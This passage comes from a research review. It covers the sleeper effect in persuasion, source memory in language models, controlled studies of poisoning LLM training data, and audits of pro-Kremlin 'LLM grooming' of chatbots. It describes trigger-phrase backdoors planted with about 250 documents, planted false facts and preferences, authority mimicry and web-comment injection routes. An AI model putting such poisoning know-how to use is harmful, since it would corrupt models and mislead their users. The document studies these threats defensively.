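3. They rate the source's trustworthiness right after the cue, before giving their own opinion.

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the cue's timing. In the last experiment, the cue was an editor's note reporting that new research had shown the article's conclusion to be false. When the note followed the full article, readers initially held about the same opinion as people who hadn't read it, but six weeks later they agreed with the article significantly more than they had at first. There was no such rise when the note came first. Only 8.4% of those interviewed about the article correctly recalled the note's content.

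The evidence that this procedure works reliably is weaker. In the computer experiments, only five of 26 tests showed a significant sleeper effect, and in four of those five the cue came after the message. One experiment included all three steps but showed no effect, apparently because readers had not discounted the messages to begin with. The strongest result came from one article on one topic.

Two years earlier, the same group had described the history of the sleeper effect as a case of confirmation bias, in which researchers keep revising their procedures until they get the result their theory predicts (Greenwald, Leippe and colleagues, 1986, *Under What Conditions Does Theory Obstruct Research Progress?*). The group also revised its procedure repeatedly over the 17 experiments, but the paper reporting them includes the failures, so readers can judge how fragile the effect is.

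### A cue that fades faster than the message

Pratkanis and colleagues rejected the dissociation hypothesis because it didn't predict that the timing of the cue would matter. In their differential decay account, the message and the cue act like two opposing messages. Each has its own effect on opinion, and the cue's effect fades faster.

Suppose a message initially raises agreement by 10 points and the cue lowers it by 10. The message's effect halves every eight weeks and the cue's every two. After *t* weeks, the total change in opinion is

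10 × 2^(−t/8) − 10 × 2^(−t/2)

The total is zero at first, 3.4 points after two weeks and about 4.7 points after five, then falls to 2.5 points by week 16. Agreement rises for a while even though both effects shrink throughout. If the cue initially lowers agreement by only 2 points, the total starts at 8 and falls from then on, so a weak cue produces no sleeper effect.

When the cue comes first, people may argue with the message as they read it, so the message never has its full effect. They may also be more likely to remember the message and the cue together. A cue that comes afterward can suppress the effect of a message that has already persuaded them.

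### What the combined studies show

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. They expressed each change in opinion in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's opinions vary. On this scale, 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Group | Average change over time |
|---|---|
| Message from a credible source | −0.21 |
| Message with a discounting cue | +0.08 |
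| No message | +0.08 |

Agreement rose slightly among people who had received a discounting cue, but opinions shifted by the same amount among people who had received no message. Overall, the studies show a relative sleeper effect but no absolute one.

Under the best conditions, the rise was about 0.25, significantly more than among people who received no message. In these studies, the cue came after the message, and people were motivated and able to think about the arguments, for instance because the topic affected them or they had read the message more than once. A rise of 0.25 would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 60th.

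The effect was also larger in studies where the cue had initially canceled more of the message's influence. The theory predicts this, but the pattern could partly be a statistical artifact, because a group whose first score is low by chance will tend to score higher the next time. Kumkale and Albarracín acknowledge that the relationship may be "a statistical necessity".

The type of cue made a considerable difference, with an average rise of 0.22 for explicit disclaimers and 0.02 for sources that lacked credibility. Timing explains part of this difference, because the disclaimers always came after the message. When the name of a distrusted source also came after the message, the average rise was 0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero. The evidence is therefore strongest for messages that people later learn are false, and weak for messages from a source with a bad reputation,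 the case that gave the effect its name.

Only 11 of the data sets recorded what people remembered about the cue. Among these, the sleeper effect was larger where fewer people remembered the cue, which fits all the memory-based explanations. Albarracín and Kumkale (2017) have since revised the theory and no longer assume that people always remember arguments better than sources.

### Source amnesia and source monitoring

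Source amnesia means remembering a claim but forgetting where it came from. It differs from the sleeper effect, which concerns what people believe. According to Schacter (1991), the psychologists Evans and Thorn coined the term "source amnesia". Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan studied it in patients with memory disorders in *Retrieval without Recollection* (1984). One of two experimenters read out invented facts about famous and unknown people, and the researchers later tested memory for the facts and for who had read them. A patient with source amnesia might recall a fact correctly without remembering that anyone had read it out.

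Source monitoring is the process of judging where a memory came from. The encyclopedia article *Source Monitoring* gives the example of deciding whether a story about a space alien invasion came from a tabloid or a news magazine. In the standard account, a 1993 paper by Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay also titled *Source Monitoring*, people usually infer the source from features of the memory, such as how vivid it is or what else they remember from the occasion, rather than retrieving a label for it. This inference can be wrong.

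A person can have source amnesia without a sleeper effect. Someone who believed a claim from the start may later forget which encyclopedia it came from without believing it any more strongly. A sleeper effect could in principle also occur without source amnesia, if a person can still name a distrusted source but no longer thinks of it when the topic comes up. Misattributing a tabloid story to a news magazine is a source-monitoring error that may or may not make the story more believable.

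### What models retain about their sources

Language models pretrained without source labels can name sources from memory, but their citations are often wrong. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues tried to improve this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024). They attached a unique identifier to each document in a set of invented biographies and trained a model on the labeled documents. They then fine-tuned the model to answer questions and cite the identifier of a document that supported each answer.

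The model learned to cite its training documents with little loss in its ability to predict ordinary text. This depended on presenting the documents in varied forms, probably because a model trained on one fixed version can learn a document's identifier as the ending of the whole text, without linking it to each fact inside. The probe for define tags depended on word order in a similar way.

Huang, Chen and colleagues extended the approach to real text, including Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, in *Cite Pretrain* (2025). Their method restated each fact in several ways and trained the model to go from the source to the fact and from the fact to the source. Citations were up to 30.2% more precise than when an identifier was just added to each document. Precision was still improving when the added text reached 16 times the size of the original corpus, so this kind of source memory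 takes a lot of extra training.

Being able to cite a source is also different from judging its reliability. Neither study tested whether being able to cite a claim's source changed how strongly the model treated the claim as true.

Models also retain some information about when they learned something. In *Fresh in Memory* (2025), Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on six similar datasets, one after another, each about different named entities. When they averaged the model's internal activity for the entities in each dataset, the six averages lay along a straight line in the order of training. A linear probe could tell early entities from late ones about 90% of the time, including entities the probe hadn't been trained on. After further fine-tuning, the model could report the stage at which it had learned about an entity with about 80% accuracy,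 for entities left out of that further fine-tuning.

The researchers found that differences in loss, confidence or overall strength of activity did not seem to explain this. Training order could serve as a proxy for source if all the text from a particular source arrived together. In ordinary pretraining, however, developers mix text from different sources, so knowing when a model learned a claim would reveal little about where the claim came from.

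Such a trace may also have no influence on what the model believes. Slocum and colleagues told models with implanted claims that their recent training had included something false, and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. Belief in the claims fell only slightly. The researchers didn't tell the models which claim was false, but a model that could recognize recently learned material might have found it that way. The models may have lacked this ability, or they may have recognized the claims as recent and believed them anyway.

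### Would a model show a sleeper effect?

In a sleeper effect, people first discount a claim and later believe it more. A model that repeats a claim from a bad source doesn't necessarily show this effect, because in many cases it may never have discounted the claim.

A sleeper effect would require low belief right after training and higher belief later. The models that rejected fabricated claims in a prompt full of warnings, but accepted them after training on the same documents, are not evidence of this. That result compares reading a document with training on it, and belief was already high when fine-tuning ended.

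"Later" also needs a different definition for a model, because its parameters don't change while it sits unused. The closest equivalent to a delay is more training on unrelated text, which can weaken what the model learned before.

The tag experiment offers a good starting point, because it produces an initial difference between trusted and distrusted sources. A test for a sleeper effect could work as follows:

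1. Teach a model that one label accompanies correct claims and another accompanies wrong ones.
2. Train it on new claims, randomly assigned to the trusted label, the distrusted label or no label. Keep a further set of claims out of training as a baseline.
3. Ask about all the claims without showing any label. The model should believe claims with the distrusted label less than claims with no label, but at least as much as the baseline claims.
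4. Continue training on text that contains none of the labels, claims or subjects, and repeat the questions at several points.

The baseline matters because further training might make a model more inclined to agree with any claim. The invented figures below show how different outcomes would look, as the percentage of claims the model accepts before and after the unrelated training:

| Outcome | Trusted label | Distrusted label | Never in training |
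|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forgetting | 70% to 45% | 30% to 20% | 10% to 10% |
| Relative sleeper effect | 70% to 40% | 30% to 30% | 10% to 10% |
| Absolute sleeper effect | 70% to 55% | 30% to 45% | 10% to 10% |
| General rise in agreement | 80% to 90% | 30% to 40% | 10% to 20% |

Only the third row would show that a claim the model had discounted became more believable. The second could result from forgetting alone, as Gillig and Greenwald argued for people. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with different claims and labels, since a small rise in one run could be due to chance. One practical advantage of testing models is that answering the questions doesn't change their parameters. In the Yale study, the first set of questions may have affected people's answers four weeks later.

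The position of the label is a problem because the effect in people is strongest when the cue comes after the message, but in the tag experiment, a tag that came after the name had little or no effect. To imitate a late cue, researchers could first train a model on claims with a neutral source label, then on separate documents reporting that this source is unreliable. If belief in the claims fell, they could continue training on unrelated text and see whether it recovered. This would work only if the model still connected each claim with its label, which might require the kind of training that teaches models to cite their sources.

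Hovland and Weiss planned a further test in which they would remind people of the source when asking for their later opinion. The same test would suit models. If the model's belief in the claims had risen, researchers could put the distrusted label back into the question. If belief then fell again, that would suggest the model had kept the link between label and claim but no longer used it unprompted, as the dissociation hypothesis proposes for people. If belief stayed high, the discount itself had probably faded.

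The result would also help explain the tag experiment. If the unreliable tag makes a model learn less from a definition, unrelated training has no hidden belief to uncover, and acceptance should stay level or fall. If the model stores both kinds of definition equally well but learns not to retrieve those with the unreliable tag, unrelated training might weaken that habit before it erases the definitions, and acceptance would rise. Such a rise, called an absolute sleeper effect, would therefore be evidence for selective retrieval. The absence of a rise would be harder to interpret, because the habit and the definitions might fade at the same rate.

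## Controlled tests of false text inserted into training data

Data poisoning means putting text into a training corpus to change what the trained model says or does. If models learn more from text that looks reliable, anyone poisoning a corpus has a reason to make false text look reliable. Most controlled tests have varied the amount of false text, but very few have varied how trustworthy it looked.

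### Who can add text and what they want

Developers collect most pretraining text from the public web, where anyone can publish a page and many sites display text by outsiders, such as readers' comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of this outside text could reach a training corpus, using archived web pages and posting nothing on real sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. If someone planted a comment on each of those pages, the planted text would survive the usual extraction and filtering on about 0.13% of all pages. The estimate covers only one developer's filters, but 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in a recent open corpus.

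Some people who plant text want the model to repeat a claim to its users, such as a political story or a product recommendation. Others want to damage the model, for example by making it useless on certain subjects. The planted behavior can be a backdoor, which appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. A planted belief needs no trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks about the subject.

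Authority mimicry means making false text look like it comes from a trusted source so that it is believed. The tag experiment shows why this might work. The reliable tag was only a string of characters that anyone could have copied. When it was accurate 95% of the time, the model absorbed the false definitions marked with it more strongly than true definitions marked with the unreliable tag.

### Number, share and competing text

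Suppose someone adds 200 false documents about a little-known river to a corpus of 10 million documents, 100 of which describe the river correctly. The false documents are 0.002% of the corpus but two-thirds of the documents about the river. If the developer builds a corpus ten times as large from similar sources and the number of false documents stays at 200, their share of the corpus falls to 0.0002%. The larger corpus also has about 1,000 correct documents about the river, five times the number of false ones.

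A result about one of these quantities may not hold for the others. Larger corpora offer no protection if only the number of false documents matters, but they do help if the amount of true text on the same subject matters, and in that case well-known facts are much safer than obscure ones.

### A trigger phrase in 250 documents

The best-known result concerns the number of poisoned documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, mostly on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each combination three times, for 72 models in total.

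The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't succeed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the data. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as the 250 documents contained.

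The poisoned documents implanted a backdoor, so the models produced gibberish after the trigger phrase but wrote normally otherwise. In a second experiment, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 false articles can make a large model believe a false claim.

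The difference matters because the clean text presumably contained nothing about the trigger phrase, so adding more of it did not contradict the poisoned documents. True text in the corpus would normally contradict a false claim about a real subject, and a larger corpus would contain more of that text. The number of documents needed to implant a false belief might therefore grow with the corpus.

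The study also does not show whether these backdoors would persist in a finished product. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German, and the team did not test the effect of the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

### Medical misinformation

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues at New York University replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation that could hurt people. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* gives the amount as 2,000 articles, or one million of 100 billion tokens.

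Clinical reviewers assessed passages written by the paper's models for harm. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) notes that the review was blinded. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical review, reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. Benchmarks are therefore a poor way to find this kind of damage. But a count of harmful passages doesn't show which planted claims the model had learned, or whether it had just become less accurate about medicine in general.

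Alber and colleagues also proposed checking the model's medical statements against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9% of harmful outputs, and 81.3% of the outputs it flagged were harmful. It doesn't require anyone to find the poisoned documents first, but it only works for claims about relations that the database covers.

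*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for medical systems that search for documents as they work, hostile instructions hidden in the retrieved material are often a more pressing risk than the training data. A false document also has a far stronger effect in the prompt than in the training data. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), a single misleading document raised the rate at which research assistants adopted a false conclusion from zero to 54.7% on average. Adding up to four more made little difference.

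### Planted preferences

Graf and colleagues tested planted opinions without a trigger. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included short passages favoring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a passage favoring that company than to the same passage with the names swapped.

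In the largest model, this rate rose from 52.5% without planted text to 63.7% when planted text made up 0.001% of the tokens, and to 71.5% at 0.1%. Most of the effect disappeared after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The largest model's rates were then between 53.6% and 54.6%, compared with 51.3% without planted text. Smaller models kept more of the preference.

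Graf and colleagues varied the share of planted text, but their results can also be roughly compared by amount, because larger models trained on more text. The 65-million-parameter model at a share of 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% each trained on between 260,000 and 290,000 planted tokens. Their preferences shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points, despite the tenfold difference in share. This suggests that the amount matters more than the share for preferences too, although the models also differed in size.

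### Planted facts

Facts a model has already learned are harder to change. Even in fine-tuning, Slocum and colleagues usually needed thousands of documents to implant a false claim.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the balance between false and true text on the same subject. They continued the pretraining of four Qwen models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 well-established facts. A true passage might say that the cheetah is the fastest land animal, and a false one that the tiger is. When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. When 50% was false, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and when 90% or more was false, they gave it over 55% of the time.

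Even with an equal split, false answers remained a minority, probably because the models had learned the correct answers in pretraining. These shares are not comparable with the 0.001% in the medical study because Churina and colleagues trained only on text about the chosen facts. In a broad corpus, a falsehood that makes up 0.001% of the text could still be most of what the corpus contains on its subject.

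Tian and Rizoiu kept the amount of text fixed and changed whether it was true. They trained eight models on 1,000 statements per country that named a false capital, such as Berlin for France, and trained matching models on the true capitals. When prompted directly, the models trained on false capitals preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time.

The researchers then used a fixed rule to pick a country's capital from eight cities, based only on a model's yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the capital was one of four listed cities. This method picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with a poisoned model than with its truthful counterpart. However, accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, partly because some answers could fit the true capital and others the false one, and together they could lead to a third city.

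Later training on true statements did not always repair the damage. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on text in which false statements about capitals replaced the true ones, and later trained it on the correct capitals. The model then preferred the correct capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A model that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% in the game after the same further training. When the false statements had appeared beside true ones, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. True text on the same subject may limit the lasting damage, but Tian and Rizoiu did not vary this factor alone.

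They also trained a model on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text.

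Seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so a check for the false number would have missed the other eight. The researchers wrote new passages to separate the two errors. The model learned the false story from the phrase "arrests for arson" even when the phrase appeared next to the correct count of 24.

The table shows what each set of researchers varied:

| Study | What the planted text taught | What varied | Range |
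|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger phrase | Number of documents and size of corpus | 100 to 500 documents |
| Alber and colleagues | Medical misinformation | Share of training tokens | As low as 0.001% |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a company | Share of training tokens | 0.001% to 0.1% |
| Slocum and colleagues | Detailed false claims | Number of documents | 500 to 40,000 |
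| Churina and colleagues | Wrong answers to factual questions | False share of text on the same facts | 10% to 100% |
| Tian and Rizoiu | False capitals | Whether the statements were true | 1,000 statements per country |

### Does imitating authority help?

The evidence for authority mimicry is mostly indirect. Besides the result with define tags, it consists of findings that fine-tuned models modestly prefer formal writing and tend to side with institutions named in a prompt. A forger could copy the tags, the formal style or the institution's name.

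The most direct evidence comes from credibility tests by Slocum and colleagues, in which naming a famous institution did not make a false claim more convincing.

Other results from the same study suggest that false documents can implant their claims even when they look fake, so making them look more official would add little. The original Llama model rated many of the training documents as highly artificial, yet training on them still implanted their claims. Labeling each one as a fake document from "Makebelievistan" reduced belief only in the most implausible claims. Across several model families with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in the planted claims was at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones.

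Imitation might matter more than these fine-tuning tests suggest when the training data contains small, similar amounts of false and true text on the same point, because a slight advantage could then decide which version the model repeats.

Nobody appears to have tested authority mimicry in pretraining. Graf and colleagues planted passages in three formats (a labeled conversation, questions and answers, and plain text), but none imitated a trusted source. At the highest share of planted text, the three formats shifted the largest model's preferences by 18.2 to 19.3 points before instruction tuning. Churina and colleagues wrote their text in five styles, including encyclopedic and academic ones, but used all five for both true and false claims. The closest pretraining result is from Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models stored more from biographies marked with a special token. The marked text was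 no more accurate than the rest, and no other text imitated the marker.

A proper test would insert the same false claims into three versions of the training data, attributing them to a respected source in one, a disreputable source in another and no source in the third. The versions would have to match in the number of documents containing the claims, those documents' share of the corpus and the amount of true text on each subject. The test need not take much computing time, since pretraining the largest model in Graf and colleagues' study took about nine hours on four multi-processor machines.

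The test should also distinguish between cues inside the text and labels that a developer adds. Anyone can write in the style of a medical journal or put a newspaper's name at the top of a page, but a forger usually can't choose the web address that a developer records for that page. A comment on a respected news site is an exception, because the developer would record the site's real address for it. If models learn more from text with that address, they might also learn more from the comment.

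## Propaganda networks and chatbot training data

It is much harder to tell whether a real propaganda campaign has changed a model than it was in the controlled tests, where researchers knew exactly what false text they had added. Outsiders can usually see the campaign's websites but not the model's training data. The most debated case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish millions of articles a year but have very few readers. It is separate from the Soviet newspaper of the same name.

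### The Pravda network

Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network's sites target particular countries, languages and politicians. They publish no original articles, only automatically translated text copied from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels. *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (February 2025), a report by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, counts 97 such sites.

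The often-cited figure of 3.6 million articles published by the network in 2024 is an estimate from early 2025. The American Sunlight Project picked ten of the network's 97 sites at random and recorded 2,134 articles in 48 hours, over half of them from the Serbian-language site. At that rate, all 97 sites would publish about 20,000 articles every two days, or more than 3.6 million a year. The true rate was probably higher, because the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. But the sites often carried identical articles, so there were far fewer distinct stories.

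The network's sites had few readers. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting an average of 29 seconds, and half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites had no search function, and scrolling sometimes failed. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the sites were probably intended for automated programs, such as the crawlers that collect web pages for search engines and training corpora. It used the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with slanted or false text so that language models absorb or retrieve it.

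The researchers also considered that the operators might want to saturate the web so that people and other websites pick up the stories, or to make claims more believable by repeating them in several places. The researchers did not test any language models.

LLM grooming can work through training data or live search. *LLM Grooming* (Danet, 2025) distinguishes a narrow sense of the term, limited to training data, from a broader one that includes live search. In live search, a chatbot looks up web pages when a user asks a question and adds their text to its prompt. A false page can affect answers within days, the answer often links to it, and the developer can block the site. To affect answers through training, a page has to get into a crawl, pass the developer's filters and change the model's parameters. This usually takes months or longer, and the answer contains no link to the page.

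### NewsGuard's audit

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells its data to AI developers, published the first audit of the network's influence on chatbots, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*. NewsGuard's analysts tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread. They presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a malicious request for misinformation. Some of the malicious requests included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards.

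Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it, and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers, about one in eight, linked to Pravda articles containing false claims.

The 33.55% figure is a poor measure of what the chatbots had learned from Pravda. It includes answers that repeated a claim but urged caution. Because a third of the prompts were malicious, a chatbot that obeyed those and answered every other question correctly would have scored 33% even if it had learned nothing from the network.

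But the chatbots also failed on ordinary questions. When NewsGuard asked whether fighters from the Azov battalion, a Ukrainian unit, had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four of the ten chatbots said yes and cited Pravda articles.

One of these answers cited an article dated February 20, 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published the audit. Developers could hardly have trained and released a new model in that time, so the claim almost certainly came from live search.

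NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", but it also used training data to explain the results. It said the outputs of Western AI systems now incorporated 3.6 million Pravda articles, although the chatbots had cited only 92 different ones. Others distorted the finding further. Meduza's headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), presented it as a discovery about training data. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Russian Propaganda Infiltrates Major AI Chatbots* (2025), applied the 33% figure to chatbot output in general.

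### The data-void explanation

A data void is a topic with so little reliable coverage that a search mostly finds unreliable pages. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue that data voids explain chatbots' references to Pravda better than manipulation does.

In April 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 yes-or-no questions. Five came from NewsGuard's audit. Three were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five were about obscure claims, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. They put each question to four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, for 416 answers in total.

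Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim. Another measure, the number of answers that linked to Pravda sites, depended on the type of question:

| Type of question | Answers | Answers with Pravda links |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure claims | 160 | 20 |

Only four of the 34 answers with links used them to support a false claim. Most of the others called the claim unverified or connected it with disinformation, though ten treated Pravda as one side of conflicting reports. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers and Grok-2 the other six.

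Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have made chatbots link to Pravda on all kinds of topics. The links appeared only for narrow questions, so the researchers conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because better sources were lacking.

Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions, so their 5% is not directly comparable to NewsGuard's 33.55%. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which falsely assumes that Ukraine's president had banned Trump's social network, and six of the ten chatbots repeated the story. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned the network, and none of the 32 answers linked to Pravda. Their sample is also effectively smaller than the total number of answers, because they asked each chatbot the same 13 questions eight times and three of the four chatbots nearly always gave consistent answers.

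The study provides little evidence about training. All four chatbots could search the web and decided when to do so. Links only show what a chatbot found in a search, because claims learned in training come without them. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, but it never linked to Pravda. It could have got those claims from its training data or other websites, or guessed.

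The grooming and data-void explanations are also compatible. A flood of false articles should have the most influence on topics where little accurate text competes with it, so the lack of links on well-known topics is weak evidence against grooming. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign designed to exploit data voids would focus on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies pro-Kremlin stories of every kind. This is a reasonable argument about the operators' aims, but a network that copies so broadly will still fill some data voids, intentionally or not.

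### NewsGuard's position and later audits

NewsGuard does not appear to have replied directly to the paper, but it had already accepted much of the data-void explanation. Four months earlier, in *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025), a co-author of the March audit, acknowledged that chatbots usually do well on heavily covered events and argued that propagandists deliberately fill the gaps where coverage is thin. One example is Jepp Hansen, an invented Danish pilot who Russian state media said had been killed in Ukraine. There was almost nothing else online about him, and several chatbots repeated the story. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much of this to blame on deliberate manipulation than about how false claims reach chatbots.

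Sadeghi also reported that by May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but were repeating Russian disinformation from other unreliable sites. Blocking the network's addresses is therefore of limited use when other sites carry the same stories.

NewsGuard's later figures are lower. Its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a failure rate of 24% on Pravda claims, compared with about 52% in March, with both rates including answers that neither repeated nor refuted the claim. In December, its *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) reported that leading chatbots repeated Russian false claims in 20% of answers to 30 prompts. The prompts may have differed in difficulty, so it is unclear how much the chatbots improved.

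NewsGuard also used the December test to promote its own product, which filters out unreliable publishers and gives the model corrections of known false claims. With the product, the rate fell to zero. This is weak evidence of how well it handles new claims, because NewsGuard's database already contained corrections of the claims in the test.

Miller's *AI Manipulation* describes a 2026 study in which the think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Of 3,000 answers, 16.6% supported or amplified the claims. Another 31% used the claims without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). Miller, who co-authored the study, stresses that planting pages for chatbots to find through live search is different from attacking their training data.

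The nonprofit Global Disinformation Index deliberately wrote questions about data voids for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of its answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. Many of these answers included a warning or a rebuttal. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%.

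One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. One of Mistral's answers was yes, "as of August 2026", a claim too recent to have come from training. In a separate test on Claude, GDI blocked 191 sites, which cut the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change.

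The audits measured different things:

| Audit | Questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claim | Route tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Neutral, leading and malicious | 33.55% | Not separated, but some cases clearly involved live search |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Neutral | 5% | Not separated |
| Demos, 2026 | About one Russian operation | 16.6% | Mainly live search |
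| GDI, 2026 | About data voids | 70% and 71%, including answers with warnings | Live search |

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test with NewsGuard, found that chatbots did "surprisingly well". A company representative objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use, and the search company DuckDuckGo made a similar point. The objection applies to most of these audits, because a high failure rate on questions about obscure propaganda doesn't measure how often ordinary users receive false answers.

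### Propaganda in a public web archive

The most direct evidence about training comes from *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. The researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training text. Each monthly release contains about two billion items.

The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even if a single release contained all of them, they would make up only about 0.002% of it. DFRLab still expects them to skew models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, and cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model. But that finding concerned a trigger phrase rather than a false claim, and DFRLab did not measure how much of the archive's text on those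 subjects came from Pravda. Many of the pages are also probably copies of the same stories, which developers may remove and which add no independent evidence.

DFRLab then looked for propaganda that a model had memorized. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it would produce the rest. They used the base version, which has no instruction tuning, because that tuning can hide what a model has memorized.

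| Text | Presence in Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| RT article on alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", part of Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | Nothing reproduced |
| News pages from Glassbridge, a pro-China network | Pages with no article text | Nothing reproduced |
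| Press release for a Chinese state television documentary | Full text | Reproduced almost word for word |
| English-language Pravda site | 37 pages in 2024, about 40,000 in 2025 | Mostly too recent to test |

Common Crawl's program could not read the text of the Glassbridge news pages because it appears only after a browser runs the page's code, which the program does not do. The program could read the press release, which Glassbridge sites also carried, because it was ordinary text.

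The result for Reliable Russian News shows that a model may not memorize text even when the archive contains a lot of it. Meta removes duplicates and low-quality text before training, so it may have filtered out the pages, or Llama may have trained on them without memorizing them well enough to reproduce them. The RT article was probably easier to memorize because the archive contained so many copies of it.

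DFRLab's test could not show whether models have memorized Pravda articles, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023 and most Pravda text is newer. The test also measured only whether Llama could reproduce text, not whether it treats the claims in that text as true. A model that has seen an RT article many times should continue it accurately when given the first sentence, but it could still label the article's claim false.

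### Intent, exposure and effect

The evidence that the network's operators want to influence AI is circumstantial. Their sites are badly designed for people but well suited to automated programs, and Viginum found that the operators try to raise the sites' search rankings. At a Moscow roundtable in January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American who produces pro-Kremlin disinformation from Russia, said that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But Dougan is known for other fake news sites, so his remark shows that propagandists were discussing the idea, not that it guided the Pravda network.

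Such boasts are also weak evidence of success. Dougan has claimed to have "infected" about 35% of the world's AI, according to UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets and confuse researchers. Western warnings can help them exaggerate. *How one invented claim becomes a chatbot's confident answer in cognitive warfare* (Mukhina, October 2026) reported a warning from Ukraine's drone commander that Russia was flooding chatbots with millions of fake articles to make them repeat its narratives as fact.

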